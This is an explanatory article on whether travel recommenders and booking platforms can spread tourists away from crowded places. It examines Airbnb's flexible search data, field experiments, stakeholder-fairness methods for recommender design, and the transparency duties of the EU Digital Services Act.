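Visitors may not want the emptiest place on the list. Marcel Bastiaansen and colleagues at Breda University of Applied Sciences showed people virtual-reality images of Amsterdam with larger or smaller crowds and recorded their brain activity. The participants were most comfortable with moderate crowds. Uncomfortable crowding made them want to move away, but an app that described a square as deserted might put people off too.

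### What people say about quieter places

Asking people about recommendations is much easier than tracking where they go. Balakrishnan and Wörndl showed 101 people four lists of Airbnb flats for an imaginary trip to Amsterdam. They told participants to look for flats that were central, cheap and well rated, but did not explain at first how each list was ordered.

| List made for | What it favoured | Positive ratings |
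|---|---|---|
| The guest | Flats close to the centre, then low prices and good ratings | 64% |
| The platform | Flats with many reviews, a sign of frequent bookings | Just under 60% |
| The city | Flats outside five central neighbourhoods | 46% |
| The host | Flats with a high price for their size | About 37% |

The city's list received fewer positive ratings than the guest's, and more negative ratings than the guest's or the host's. The test design partly explains this, because the researchers had told people to want a central flat and then removed the central flats. Nearly half still liked the list, which is perhaps more surprising. These flats were cheaper, and several comments mentioned price. People seem to have minded a long tram ride less than a high bill, which suggests that a platform could make outer districts attractive by showing clearly how much guests would save there.

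When asked about principles, 74 of the same 101 people accepted that other factors would sometimes give them results that didn't match their wishes perfectly, and 76 thought that a recommender should put their needs before those of other parties. At least 49 must have agreed with both. These views can be consistent, because someone can accept a small sacrifice but still expect to come first. A platform could therefore quote the same survey for or against a bonus for residents.

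Labels are another way to influence choices. In *A User Interface Study on Sustainable City Trip Recommendations*, Banerjee, Mahmudov and Wörndl (2024) showed mock-ups of a travel app to 200 Europeans who listed travel as an interest. Each city had coloured labels for emissions, popularity and season, along with an overall sustainability score. Participants rated how helpful the labels were in choosing a more sustainable trip. Fifty-three per cent found the colour-coded overall score very or extremely helpful, compared with 48 per cent for labels such as "quiet" and "crowded", 38 per cent for popularity labels, and 22 per cent for transport emissions.

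Four of the five possible answers were some degree of "helpful", so a lukewarm participant would still have counted as fairly positive. According to the paper's abstract, the labels "significantly influence users towards lower-carbon footprint options", but nobody in the study booked or even chose a trip. A label can also help people find popular places rather than avoid them. One of the popularity labels was "hotspot", which a first-time visitor might use to decide where to go.

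*Can local tours disperse tourists from city centres?* reports less hopeful results from a choice experiment that offered young travellers tours led by locals as alternatives to the main attractions. The travellers preferred food tours to the central sights, but overall they strongly favoured the main attractions. Calling a tour sustainable made it less attractive. The study concludes that gentle measures like these may work on certain people but are unlikely to change tourists' behaviour substantially.

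A milder approach is to offer one sustainable alternative alongside each unsustainable suggestion. *Multistakeholder Fairness in Tourism* (2025) links this idea to work on Venice by Banik, Banerjee and Wörndl (2023). Their paper, *Understanding User Perspectives on Sustainability and Fairness in Tourism Recommender Systems*, studied how people see sustainable travel suggestions. Banerjee and colleagues cite the study as showing that such suggestions can encourage tourists to consider less popular destinations. Pairing should annoy fewer people because the famous sight stays on the screen, but tourists who consider an alternative may still not go there.

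### Should the app say why?

Differences in how the quieter option was presented may help explain why the choice experiment and the Overijssel experiment had different results. In the choice experiment, young travellers saw a tour with a virtuous label and may have suspected that it would be dull. In Overijssel, people with the quiet map saw attractions in colour in an app called Saar's Tips, a name that suggests a friend's favourites rather than provincial policy. Mitas told Fortune that the source that reaches people most easily and makes the experience sound the most fun will win.

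If so, destinations have a reason to keep quiet about their motives. But 82 of Balakrishnan and Wörndl's 101 respondents wanted a recommender to tell them when it took other parties' interests into account. The researchers also explained the reasons behind the four lists afterwards and asked people whether knowing them would have affected their choices, but answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence. A better test would be to give two groups the same quiet map and tell only one of them that the province wanted to relieve Giethoorn. If both groups went to the same places, a DMO could be open about its aims without weakening the map's effect.

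### What Giethoorn's gain would mean for Blokzijl

The field experiments show that tips can change tourists' movements, at least among volunteers. None of them surveyed residents, so they don't show whether anyone living in Overijssel, Copenhagen or Amsterdam was better off. Even a citywide survey might not have settled this. Mitas and colleagues cite evidence that the average Amsterdam resident still felt positive about tourist numbers in 2017, while life in a few heavily visited neighbourhoods had got worse.

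Suppose Giethoorn has 3,000 visitors on a summer day, and 300 of them switch from a popular map to a quiet one. If the odds ratio of 0.12 applied to visits, about 264 of them would stay away, and the village would be 9 per cent less busy, or 5 per cent at the cautious end of the range, a ratio of 0.5. People who live beside the canals might barely notice. But if all 264 went to Blokzijl, and Blokzijl normally had 300 visitors a day, its visitor numbers would nearly double.

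Mitas and Klijs warn that sending tourists to a quiet trail can wear down the path, fill nearby residential streets with parked cars, and bring complaints about missing signs and bins. The European Union's *Spreading tourists new areas can just create new overtourism hotspots* likewise advises destination managers not to assume that dispersal will benefit residents. Managers could reduce the risk by adding bins and parking before they recommend a place.

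Businesses near the famous sights may object for the opposite reason. When news of the Amsterdam experiment spread, worried attraction operators contacted local policymakers. One DMO manager told Mitas and Klijs, on condition of anonymity, that stakeholders call immediately when the best-known attractions are removed from the website: "They think we've gone mad".

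## What have platforms that try to spread demand achieved?

A booking platform can change the first screen that all its users see, often before they have chosen a city, whereas a tourist board's map reaches only the people who open it. Airbnb changed its first screen in 2021 and 2022, and called the new search tools a "tech-driven solution to mass tourism".

### Searching for "anywhere"

An ordinary search box asks for a destination and dates. In *How Airbnb Supports Sustainable Travel in Europe*, Airbnb (2022) argued that this limits people to the places they can think of, so most of them search for the same ones. The simulations of Rome also assume that tourists choose only among places they know.

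The first changes came in 2021, when Airbnb introduced flexible destinations, which let guests browse homes they might otherwise have missed, and flexible dates, such as "a weekend" or "a month" (Airbnb, 2021). A third option, flexible matching, added homes just outside the guest's search criteria. In May 2022 the company redesigned its home page around 56 categories of home, from castles to windmills, and played down the search bar (Fast Company Middle East, *Airbnb is launching its biggest redesign in a decade*). According to Rental Scale-Up's *How do Airbnb categories work* (2022), the page opened by default on "Anywhere, Any week", so people saw homes before they had entered a destination.

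Airbnb's report mentions no ranking penalty for crowded cities, so any dispersal had to come from what people found while browsing. Choosing farm stays will rarely lead someone to central Barcelona, but choosing homes with striking design might.

### Who searches without a destination?

Airbnb compared bookings made with the flexible tools to those made through traditional search between 12 September and 7 October. About one stay in 20 came through the flexible tools.

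| Where or when | Flexible bookings compared with traditional ones |
|---|---|
| Europe's 20 most popular destinations on Airbnb | −17.5% |
| Destinations outside the top 400 | +35.5% |
| Lisbon, outside the centre | +42.6% |
| Amsterdam, outside the inner limits | +32.5% |
| Barcelona, old town (Ciutat Vella) | −13.4% |
| Rome, central District 1 | −8.1% |
| Weekday nights | +5.7% |

These are relative differences, so if 20 of every 100 traditional bookers chose a top-20 destination, 16.5 of every 100 flexible bookers would do so. Flexible bookers were just as happy with their stays, rating them 4.76 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.74 for traditional bookers.

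Airbnb presented the differences as evidence that its tools were "diverting bookings", but the guests had chosen how to search. A family that wants a pool somewhere warm is more likely to search "anywhere" than a couple invited to a wedding in Paris, and was less likely to book in Paris to begin with.

Suppose 19,000 guests know where they want to go, and 3,800 of them (20 per cent) book in the top 20. Another 1,000 are undecided and use flexible search, and 165 of them (16.5 per cent) book there. If Airbnb removed flexible search and those 1,000 guests booked the same homes by typing place names, the top 20 would still get 3,965 bookings. Airbnb's comparison would have shown that flexible-search users were 17.5 per cent less likely to book in the top 20, although the tool had diverted nobody.

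The comparison could also miss some diversion, because a guest who discovered a village while browsing castles and searched for it by name a week later might count as a traditional booker. This error is probably the smaller of the two, since people use flexible search mainly because they are undecided.

Airbnb also reported that flexible search led guests about five miles (eight kilometres) further from their "initial intended location". This figure is hard to interpret for people who named no location.

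An A/B test would have avoided these problems. Airbnb could have shown the old home page to a random half of its users and compared all bookings in the two groups, including those by people who didn't use the flexible tools. The company runs such tests on ranking changes, but the report doesn't mention one here. Some diversion is still plausible, since randomised experiments in Overijssel and Copenhagen found that tips can change where people go.

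### How much would it matter if the tools did all of it?

We can accept Airbnb's reading for the moment and assume that the tools caused the whole difference. Write s for the share of bookings that would have gone to the top 20 without them. With 5 per cent of stays affected, the new share is

0.95 × s + 0.05 × (1 − 0.175) × s = 0.991 × s

The top 20's share therefore falls by about 0.9 per cent, for example from 2,000 of every 10,000 bookings to about 1,982. By the same arithmetic, destinations outside the top 400 gain about 1.8 per cent.

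The effect on a crowded district is smaller still, because most visitors don't use Airbnb. Barcelona's old town has 22,375 beds in hotels, hostels and guesthouses and 3,253 in short-term rentals, according to city figures in Airbnb's *Overtourism in the EU* (2025). If one in 20 Barcelona bookings was flexible, the tools would have cut Airbnb bookings in the old town by 0.7 per cent. Even if Airbnb guests filled every rental bed and all beds were equally busy, the number of people sleeping there would have fallen by only about 0.08 per cent.

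A guest who booked outside the old town may also have come back in the morning. A couple who sleep eight kilometres out can still spend every day in the same squares, travelling 16 kilometres a day to do so. The immediate neighbours of the old-town flat would have a quieter staircase, but the square would be just as full. In high season, someone else would soon book the flat.

Airbnb's report also shows a much larger change. The share of its European trips going to the ten most visited EU cities fell from 20 per cent in 2019 to 14 per cent in 2022, a relative fall of 30 per cent. Even on the generous reading, the flexible tools could explain about a thirtieth of that fall. The pandemic better explains the rest because, as the report describes, visitors from outside Europe stayed at home and Europeans took their holidays in the countryside.

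### A smaller share of a larger number

A city's share can fall while its visitor numbers rise. If the ten cities' share of trips fell from 20 to 14 per cent while total trips grew by more than 43 per cent, the cities would have had more trips than before.

At Airbnb homes that get most of their bookings in July and August, summer got busier even though its share of nights fell. These homes had over 50 per cent more nights in the first half of 2022 than in the first half of 2019, which Airbnb cites as a sign that travel is spreading to quieter months. But they also had 36 per cent more nights in July and August.

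Growth in the whole market can quickly outweigh an effect as small as 0.9 per cent. Eurostat's *Tourism nights booked online up 5.3% in Q2 2026* (2026) counts 258.8 million guest nights in EU short-term rentals booked through Airbnb, Booking or Expedia between April and June, 13.1 million more than a year earlier. Suppose the 20 most popular destinations had a fifth of the nights in 2025, or 49.1 million. If their share were 0.9 per cent lower in 2026, they would still have 51.3 million, over two million more than the year before. To keep their number of nights constant, their share would have to fall by 5 per cent, and by another 5 per cent the next year if growth continued at the same rate.

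For Japan's cherry-blossom season, AAP's *From K-Drama to Second-City Sakura* reports a "clear pivot" to smaller cities, with bookings up 89.7 per cent in Sendai and 56.2 per cent in Sapporo, against 31.5 per cent in Tokyo. But Tokyo started from a much higher level. If it had 1,000 bookings and Sendai had 50, Tokyo would have gained 315 and Sendai about 45. Because Tokyo's bookings still grew, people living near its famous cherry trees would not have noticed a pivot.

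Airbnb judges city regulations by the total number of tourist nights, not by shares. *Overtourism in the EU* reports that Airbnb stays in Amsterdam fell by more than half in the five years after the city restricted them in 2018, yet tourist nights there rose from 20.5 million in 2018 to 22.9 million in 2024. Barcelona's rose from 32.6 million to 37.4 million. Airbnb concludes that restricting short-term rentals has not solved overtourism. By that standard, its own search tools have not solved it either. Neither comparison is very informative, because nights might have grown faster without the restrictions or the tools.

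Hotels disputed the report, in which Airbnb blames them for most of the crowding. PhocusWire's *European hotels rebuff Airbnb overtourism claims* quotes Fabián González, a market analyst, who thinks a company studying its own impact is likely to be biased. He would prefer a study by a neutral organisation.

### The end of Categories

Airbnb dropped Categories in 2025, three years after launching them. Skift's *Airbnb’s Categories Were Meant to Reinvent the Search Box* explains that they stopped being useful once the company sold more than homes. The app now has tabs for homes, experiences and services, and a traditional search box for destination and dates. A few filters for property types remain, according to Hospitality Today's *Airbnb drops category search* (2025). On Airbnb's community forum, a host posting as Kitty-and-Creek0 wrote that guests had loved the feature and now found searching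 tedious. A community manager replied that the new home page made room for experiences and services.

The company removed Categories, its best-known tool for spreading demand, for reasons unrelated to dispersal. If Categories did bring guests to small places, those places lost them because of a decision about the app's layout.

Airbnb still suggests destinations to undecided users, but with a model that learns from bookings, described by Guo, Xu and colleagues in *Recommending Travel Destinations to Help Users Explore*. For each past booking, the engineers create 14 training examples. Seven show what the user had booked, viewed and searched for as of each of the seven days before the booking. The other seven, from random days up to a year before, show only earlier bookings, to imitate someone who hasn't opened the app for months. The model learns to predict the city and the wider region the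 user booked. Airbnb uses it to suggest cities when someone clicks on the search bar, and to choose homes for emails to people who gave up on a search.

In A/B tests, the search-bar suggestions raised bookings in regions where English is not the main language. Guo and colleagues mention no goals for spreading demand or for residents. The model may still spread some guests out, because it learns that someone interested in San Francisco might also consider San Jose. Some users were glad to find cheaper homes in a neighbouring city. But if most past guests in a region booked its most famous city, the model will learn to suggest that city.

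Airbnb's *2026 Summer Release* (2026) puts even more emphasis on famous places. It adds hotels in 20 "top destinations", including Paris, London and Rome, and offers over 3,000 experiences at landmarks such as the Tower of London and the Taj Mahal. A year earlier, the company had argued that hotels in busy city centres were the main problem. The change makes commercial sense. According to The Next Web's *Airbnb is adding hotels, car rentals and luggage storage* (2026), hotels let Airbnb back into cities that restrict short-term rentals, such as New York.

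### Dispersal without a diversion figure

Airbnb's 2023 report on dispersal in the United States came out roughly half a year after the European report, and flexible search again accounted for about one stay in 20. Flexible bookers were nearly 15 per cent less likely than traditional ones to stay in two downtown districts of Toronto, and about 25 per cent less likely to stay in the most popular district of San Diego. This comparison has the same flaw as the European one.

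Later reports rely more on where the homes are. In 2024, 59 per cent of Airbnb's guest nights in the EU were outside cities, and half of its EU guests said they would not have visited the neighbourhood they stayed in without an Airbnb there. The company also says that in the ten most visited EU cities, over 260,000 guests stayed in neighbourhoods without a hotel. If each stayed four nights, that would be about a million nights, compared with around 180 million in Paris, Rome, Barcelona and Madrid alone the year before.

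In a March 2026 report on its role in the EU, Airbnb (2026) urged cities such as Amsterdam and Barcelona to stop promoting crowded hotspots and send visitors elsewhere. It also listed the money it is putting into less-visited areas, including €50 million over three years in Spain and a €1 million fund in Germany. Such spending may help a village more than a search filter would, because it can pay for things that both visitors and residents use.

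Airbnb's report on Asia and the Pacific, *Beyond the beaten track*, includes a YouGov survey of 7,076 travellers. One in four said they would not have visited a rural destination if Airbnb or something similar had not been available. Airbnb presents this as a benefit, and for rural hosts it is. But the survey doesn't show what these travellers would have done instead. Rural lodging took some pressure off cities if they would otherwise have gone to Tokyo or Sydney, but if they would have stayed at home, it added to total travel without easing pressure anywhere.

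The second possibility may be common, because residents of the same country accounted for two thirds of check-ins at non-urban homes in the region, and for more than 90 per cent in South Korea and India. When a family from Seoul spends a weekend in the hills, the crowded parts of Seoul do not have fewer tourists. The same doubt applies to recent European figures. According to Airbnb's *Short-haul, domestic stays lead European summer travel* (2026), domestic trips grew faster than international ones in most European markets in summer 2026, and more than two thirds of Airbnb's summer bookings in Germany were in rural regions (Airbnb, 2026). Holidays closer to home may well cause fewer emissions, but we cannot count them as diverted from Paris or Palma without knowing what people would otherwise have done.

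### Is overtourism "a concentration problem"?

Klook, a platform that sells tours, tickets and transport in Asia, makes a similar case. Its co-founder Ethan Lin told a conference in Macau in September 2026 that overtourism is "a concentration problem, not a volume problem", and that AI helps to spread tourists out (Ang (2026), *AI solves overtourism’s ‘concentration problem’ by helping people find hidden gems*). Lin's diagnosis fits a temple with an hour's queue when an equally beautiful one is nearby, but it fits an island like Mallorca less well, because visitors use water and produce waste wherever on the island they sleep.

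The evidence on AI comes mainly from Klook's own survey of young travellers in Asia, in which 57 per cent had used AI to find new destinations or experiences. TTG Asia's *Travellers prioritise experiences despite rising costs* (2026) adds that 36 per cent went on to book. Only 33 per cent named AI suggestions as a trusted source, compared with 58 per cent for verified reviews. A new experience could also be a restaurant that has just opened in the centre of Kyoto, so the 57 per cent figure does not necessarily reflect travel to less crowded places.

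In the same survey, 77 per cent of respondents had included a side trip to a lesser-known place on their last holiday, and for 34 per cent it was the highlight. These trips probably made people happy and brought money to places that get little of it. But a side trip takes a day away from Kyoto only if the holiday stays the same length. Destination NSW's *New report reveals strong travel intentions for 2026* found that two thirds of travellers planned several destinations per trip and describes big cities as "gateways" to places beyond them, but a city used this way still receives all the visitors who pass through it.

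At the same conference, Mastercard's chief economist for the region, David Mann, said that people who pay for AI subscriptions are more likely to visit less-visited places. This comparison has the same weakness as Airbnb's, because people who pay for AI may be richer, or may travel more often and have already seen the famous sights.

Klook has partners with an interest in regional tourism. TTG Asia's *Klook, KTO renew partnership to drive regional tourism in South Korea* (2026) reports on its work with South Korea's tourism organisation. Klook (2025) also announced packages of transport and stays at traditional inns in lesser-known parts of Japan, which it said would tackle overtourism. However, a company that sells tickets earns more when travellers add such a trip to a visit to Kyoto than when they take it instead, so it has little reason to make sure the packages draw visitors away from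 Kyoto.

On Agoda, a hotel-booking platform, searches for smaller Asian cities grew 15 per cent faster than those for major tourist centres over two years and made up 34 per cent of the total in early 2025, according to AltexSoft's *Lesser-Known Asian Cities Will Shake Up Travel in 2026*. Searches measure interest rather than visits, but the two can rise together. In Itoshima, a coastal town in Japan, Airbnb searches rose by 67 per cent in a year and nights stayed by 59 per cent.

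### What a village can gain

The case for dispersal is strongest in places that want visitors and have room for them. Sambuca, a Sicilian village of about 6,000 people, has been losing population and began selling houses for one euro in 2019. Airbnb restored one of them and lent it to a French family for a year. An extra guest in Sambuca might help keep a café open, while one in Palma's old quarter adds to the number of strangers in residents' buildings.

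Households earn modest sums. Airbnb's 2022 report put typical earnings at about €1,100 for EU hosts offering farm stays and €1,500 for those near a vineyard. That could pay for a new boiler, but it isn't enough to allow a young family to stay in the village.

Guests also spend money outside the home. In the YouGov survey, travellers reported spending an average of $157.51 each on a rural trip. Airbnb claims that this money stays in the community, but only some of it will, because groceries were among the main purchases and a village shop has to buy most of its stock from somewhere else.

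These gains don't depend on relieving a crowded city. If a recommender brings 1,000 people to Sambuca who would otherwise have stayed at home, it helps Sambuca but does nothing for Palma. It makes sense to judge a platform's help for small places separately from its help for crowded ones, because many of its figures are evidence only that it helps small places.

### Tourists in the backstage

The main objection to dispersal is that it brings tourism into places and times that residents had to themselves. A Travel Tomorrow commentary, summarised by the EU Tourism Platform, calls these "backstage" areas, the streets and months in which people go about everyday life. According to the commentary, residents lose their break from tourism when visitors spread to the outskirts or the off-season. The commentary doesn't measure this effect, but Airbnb's own data show a similar shift in bookings. Flexible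 bookers chose more weekday nights, when neighbours have work the next day, and more homes on the edge of the city.

In 2022, Airbnb hosts in the US earned over $10.5 billion in areas without hotels, which Airbnb regards as money for communities that tourism used to miss. Nearly three quarters of San Diego's census tracts, areas of about 4,000 people, have Airbnb listings but no hotel. Many of these tracts must be ordinary residential neighbourhoods, where the households that earn money from guests are often not the ones disturbed by them.

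Whether spreading visitors reduces the total harm depends on how harm grows with their number. Suppose 1,000 tourists stay in the centre and 100 in an outer district, and 100 of them move from the centre to the outer district. Count tourists in hundreds. If harm grows with the square of the number, the total falls:

before: 10² + 1² = 101

after: 9² + 2² = 85

If it grows with the square root, the total rises:

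before: √10 + √1 = 4.16

after: √9 + √2 = 4.41

The square of visitor numbers is a reasonable model of the harm from crowding on buses and pavements, where each extra person adds more harm than the last. For a block of flats, the square root of the number of holiday lets may be closer, because the first let changes the building more than the tenth. Spreading visitors out could therefore relieve a city's streets while making its housing feel less like home. The evidence that holiday lets push up rents also applies in the outer district.

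New destinations can also become crowded. In August 2026 Airbnb paired three entertainers with three small American towns, Hot Springs, Bemidji and Gibsonton, for each to present to their audience. The company's survey for the campaign found that 63 per cent of Gen Z travellers saw being among the first people they know to visit a place as a status symbol (Airbnb's *74% of Gen Z want small town trips over big cities* (2026)). These travellers may move on once others arrive, which would spread visits over many towns but leave each with a short boom and perhaps holiday flats it no longer needs.

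A platform could limit this by promoting a place only while it has room. *Beyond the beaten track* instead defines an emerging destination as one where Airbnb takes less than $30 million a year in bookings. Its list of fast growers includes Thalang, a district on the long-popular Thai island of Phuket. At $150 a night, $30 million covers 200,000 nights, so a town of 3,000 people could have nearly 550 holiday homes full every night of the year and still count as emerging.

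## Who decides how much residents count, and why would a platform comply?

Someone has to decide when a small town is full, and how much a quiet street matters compared with giving a tourist their first choice. In the two-town example, raising the destination's weight from 0.18 to 0.24 sends 600 of 1,000 tourists to the valley instead of 400. No algorithm can determine which weight is right. On most platforms, engineers and product managers probably make this decision, even if only by leaving the weight at zero.

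In *Multistakeholder Fairness in Tourism*, Müllner and colleagues compare how researchers in tourism management and computer science decide what is fair. They narrowed 180 search results to 44 publications, 24 from tourism management and 20 from computer science. Tourism management researchers tend to ask the people affected what they consider fair, for example in workshops. Computer scientists tend to pick a measure that fits into an algorithm, often without consulting residents or small businesses. To judge whether a region benefits, tourism management researchers look at employment and quality of life, while computer scientists look at how many different places the system recommends.

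A recommender can pursue a goal such as relieving overtourism only once it is expressed as a number, so workshops cannot replace measures. Müllner and colleagues suggest reducing popularity bias, but this is a weak substitute because a system without any popularity bias can still fill the streets around the Sagrada Família. Residents at a workshop might have pointed this out. But the review compares how the two fields define fairness, so it does not show that consulting residents leaves them better off.

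### Who is in the room?

A workshop helps only if the right people attend. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines a tool that Allegheny County, in the US, has used since 2016 to score families for the risk of child maltreatment. The county presented its consultation as a model of responsible practice, but the "external stakeholders" were staff, caseworkers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. The official documents don't list the concerns of affected families among the things the designers considered.

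The same could easily happen in tourism. A platform that wanted local views in Palma would find it easiest to call the DMO and the hotel association, because they have offices and staff. The family next door has neither, and the person who could not find a flat may already live in another town.

*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a procedure that gives ordinary people more control over an algorithm that chooses which projects to fund. A committee of citizens first agrees on the fields that matter to them, and these become parameters of the allocation rule. After the rule runs, each participant gets a receipt showing how it spent their share of a virtual budget. A city could similarly ask a panel of residents to cap the number of visitors the app sends to each district, and later show them how many it sent.

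### Models that vote

A panel can't meet every time a tourist opens an app, but computer models of its members' views could vote for them. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) had each participant build a model of their own views. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a charity whose volunteers drive donated food to organisations that need it. Staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations all took part. The algorithm uses the models' votes to decide which organisation gets each donation, and a fairer choice may mean a longer drive.

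For each donation, every model ranks the possible recipients, and a voting method called the Borda rule combines the rankings. With three options, a first choice gets 2 points, a second choice 1 and a last choice none. Suppose a city used the same method to decide which of three places its app should promote on a busy afternoon:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
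| 4 tenants in the old quarter | Outer district | Harbour | Old quarter |
| 3 shopkeepers in the old quarter | Old quarter | Harbour | Outer district |
| 2 residents of the outer district | Harbour | Old quarter | Outer district |

The harbour wins with 11 points, against 8 for each of the others, though nobody who lives there has voted. If three harbour residents joined and ranked the outer district first, the old quarter second and the harbour last, the outer district would win with 14 points, against 11 for each of the others. The voting rule is the same in both cases, so the result depends on whom the city invited.

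Lee and colleagues report that participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs and considered the combined algorithm fair. On historical data, it distributed food more equally than the human dispatchers had and was no less efficient. This is the best evidence here that affected people can help design a working algorithm. However, all the participants already dealt with the charity, so they were much easier to find than a neighbour who has never used Airbnb.

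*What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* raises the more basic objection that collecting individual preferences may hold back social justice, because people can only rank the options in front of them. Its example is the assignment of students to schools. In tourism, a tenant asked to choose between the harbour and the outer district cannot say that fewer tourists should come.

### Software agents for each concern

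Burke and others have developed a recommender in which small programs, called fairness agents, represent groups instead of individuals. Aird, Štefancová and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice for Heterogeneous Fairness in Recommendation*, describe the latest tests of this system, SCRUF-D. Each agent calculates how fairly recent recommendations have treated its group, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that they met the target. It also estimates how well its group's items suit the current user. In one version, a lottery then picks the agent that may influence the list:

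chance of being picked ∝ (1 − fairness) × suitability²

Suppose an agent for old-quarter residents has a fairness of 0.5, and one for small cafés has 0.8. A tourist's past choices give the residents' agent a suitability of 1/3 and the cafés' agent 2/3. The residents' agent then has a 38 per cent chance of influencing the tourist's recommendations, although its group has fared worse. Taking suitability into account spares the tourists who would mind most, but the agent rarely influences people who are determined to visit the old quarter.

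The system then combines the chosen agent's ranking with the ordinary one. Voting rules can do this, but adding a simple bonus to the agent's items worked best. Aird and colleagues tested the system on film ratings and on small loans to borrowers around the world. For the loans, one agent promoted large loans, another promoted countries that rarely receive funding, and a third promoted neglected sectors. The bonus raised the combined fairness score above 0.9 out of 1 with no noticeable loss of accuracy. Always picking the worst-off agent, regardless of the user, was also fair but much less accurate.

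The borrowers had no say in this. Aird and colleagues call their choice of fairness measures somewhat arbitrary and have not yet done the consultation needed to choose suitable ones. Setting up such agents also takes considerable work. *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* (2026) left SCRUF-D out of its comparisons because each concern would have needed its own utility function, tuned separately for each of four datasets.

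In *Fair Agents*, Forster, Müllner and colleagues (2026) propose a version with language models and use tourism as their main example. One agent would represent the traveller, another the providers, and one or more the third parties, perhaps with separate agents for social and environmental concerns. Researchers would use surveys, interviews or workshops to find out what third parties want, then put the findings into each agent's instructions. Every agent would draw up its own list, and a voting rule would combine the lists.

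Language-model agents tend to conform when they discuss a decision, and the first or most articulate one can dominate. However, Forster and colleagues cite a comparison in which mediation by a language model could favour marginalised groups, while voting tended to maximise total utility. This matters for residents of a small old quarter, who are easily outvoted.

| Method | Who decides what counts | Tests so far |
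|---|---|---|
| *WeBuildAI* | Staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations | A year with real participants, then historical data |
| *Komitee Equal Shares* | A committee of citizens | Choosing projects to fund |
| SCRUF-D | Researchers | Film ratings and small loans |
| *Fair Agents* | Third parties, through surveys or workshops | None yet |

None of these tests put residents in charge of a travel recommender.

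### Who speaks for a divided town, or for the sea?

Residents disagree with each other, as the shopkeepers and tenants in the example do. A citywide vote doesn't solve this, because if 5,000 of a city's 100,000 inhabitants live in the old quarter, the other 95,000 could vote to keep the tourists there. Letting each district set its own cap protects the minority, but the caps may total less than the number of visitors. With 10,000 visitors a day and five districts that each accept 1,500, the app has nowhere to send the remaining 2,500. The city would then have to reduce the number of visitors or persuade some districts to accept more, since a recommender can do neither.

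Someone has to represent an ecosystem in a workshop, and the people who earn their living from it don't always do so reliably. Müllner and colleagues mention a study of dive tourism in Malaysia in which some of those involved focused on income and neglected environmental sustainability, even though divers presumably come to see healthy reefs.

An environmental agent like the one in *Fair Agents* would at least give the environment a vote, but its influence would depend on how many other agents there were. One vote in three might protect a seagrass meadow, while one in ten probably would not, even though the number of anchors the meadow can withstand doesn't depend on the number of agents. A fixed limit outside the vote makes more sense here, and an elected council could set it on biologists' advice.

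### What the platform would lose

A platform that earns a commission on each booking has little reason to accept such limits on its own. Suppose 100 couples would each book a €400 flat in the old quarter, and the platform takes 15 per cent, or €60. If it moves these flats down the list, suppose 25 couples book a €300 flat in the modern district instead, 15 book an old-quarter flat on a rival site, and the other 60 book as before. The platform now earns €4,725 instead of €6,000. The old quarter has only 25 fewer stays, because the 15 couples who switched sites still stay there.

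If every platform applied the same rule and all 40 couples accepted the modern district, the platform would earn €5,400 and the old quarter would have 40 fewer stays. A common rule could therefore cost each company less and help residents more. No company gets this result alone, which is a good argument for regulation.

Platforms have a stronger incentive to reduce crowding when it spoils what they sell. A traveller who queues for two hours may leave a bad review or choose another city next time, so a company that sells tickets has a reason to recommend a quieter hour or museum. It has no such reason to consider rents, which most guests never notice.

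Fear of stricter rules could also motivate platforms. According to Scale Rentals' *Wire Weekly*, a trade newsletter, Barcelona plans to eliminate all 10,000 of its licensed tourist flats by November 2028. A platform would lose far more from such a ban than from a modest penalty in its ranking. But a platform that adopts the penalty can't prevent a ban if its competitors don't adopt it too, so each has a reason to let the others act instead.

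A DMO does not depend on commissions the way a platform does, which may be why the most detailed field experiment had a DMO's support. A DMO does face pressure from local attractions, though.

### Is it manipulation?

A tourist who asks for the best flats might feel manipulated if the list is adjusted to benefit the neighbours. The usual reply is that no ranking is neutral. Every ranking steers people, so a platform can only choose between different aims. Airbnb's ranking favours flats that guests are likely to book, and Expedia's experimental formula included the company's commission.

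This reply justifies having a term for residents, but not hiding it, because travellers reasonably assume that a list headed "recommended for you" is for them. How the platform steers travellers also matters. Moving a flat from third to twelfth place leaves it available to anyone who scrolls, whereas falsely claiming that it is fully booked would take the choice away. A platform probably shouldn't act on a reason that its operators would be embarrassed to print above the list.

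EU law already requires platforms to disclose some information about how their recommenders work. The main law is the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, which Reviglio and Fabbri (2024) describe as the first supranational regulation on the transparency and controllability of recommenders. Article 27, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language in their terms and conditions. They must name the most significant criteria and any options users have to change those parameters. The law firm Freshfields adds that platforms must explain the relative importance of the parameters but don't have to describe every one.

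A platform's terms and conditions might therefore omit a small bonus that only breaks ties between similar flats, but a weight that changes the recommendation for 400 people in 1,000 would be hard to call minor.

Few travellers are likely to read the terms and conditions. A better form of disclosure would be a line above the results, such as "We show quieter districts first in July", with a switch to turn this ordering off. The ordering could still redirect many travellers even if some turned it off. For example, if only the 100 who lose most among the 400 people sent to the valley used the switch, 300 would still go, and the tourists' total loss would fall from 50 units to 30.

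The DSA also requires very large platforms to offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. Sorting by popularity would qualify, although it could send even more people to the busiest places.

### Do systemic risks include a crowded street?

Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, have further duties. According to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026), Article 34 requires them to assess systemic risks from the design and use of their services, including their algorithms. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. Booking.com is one of these platforms, and its *Digital Services Act* page reports well over 45 million monthly EU users for the second half of 2025.

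The law names particular kinds of risk, and housing, tourism and the environment are not among them. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* lists illegal content, fundamental rights, public security, elections and civic discourse, public health, physical and mental wellbeing, and the safety of minors. These categories are broad and ambiguous, so a regulator could perhaps argue that sleepless nights affect wellbeing, but rising rents would be harder to fit in.

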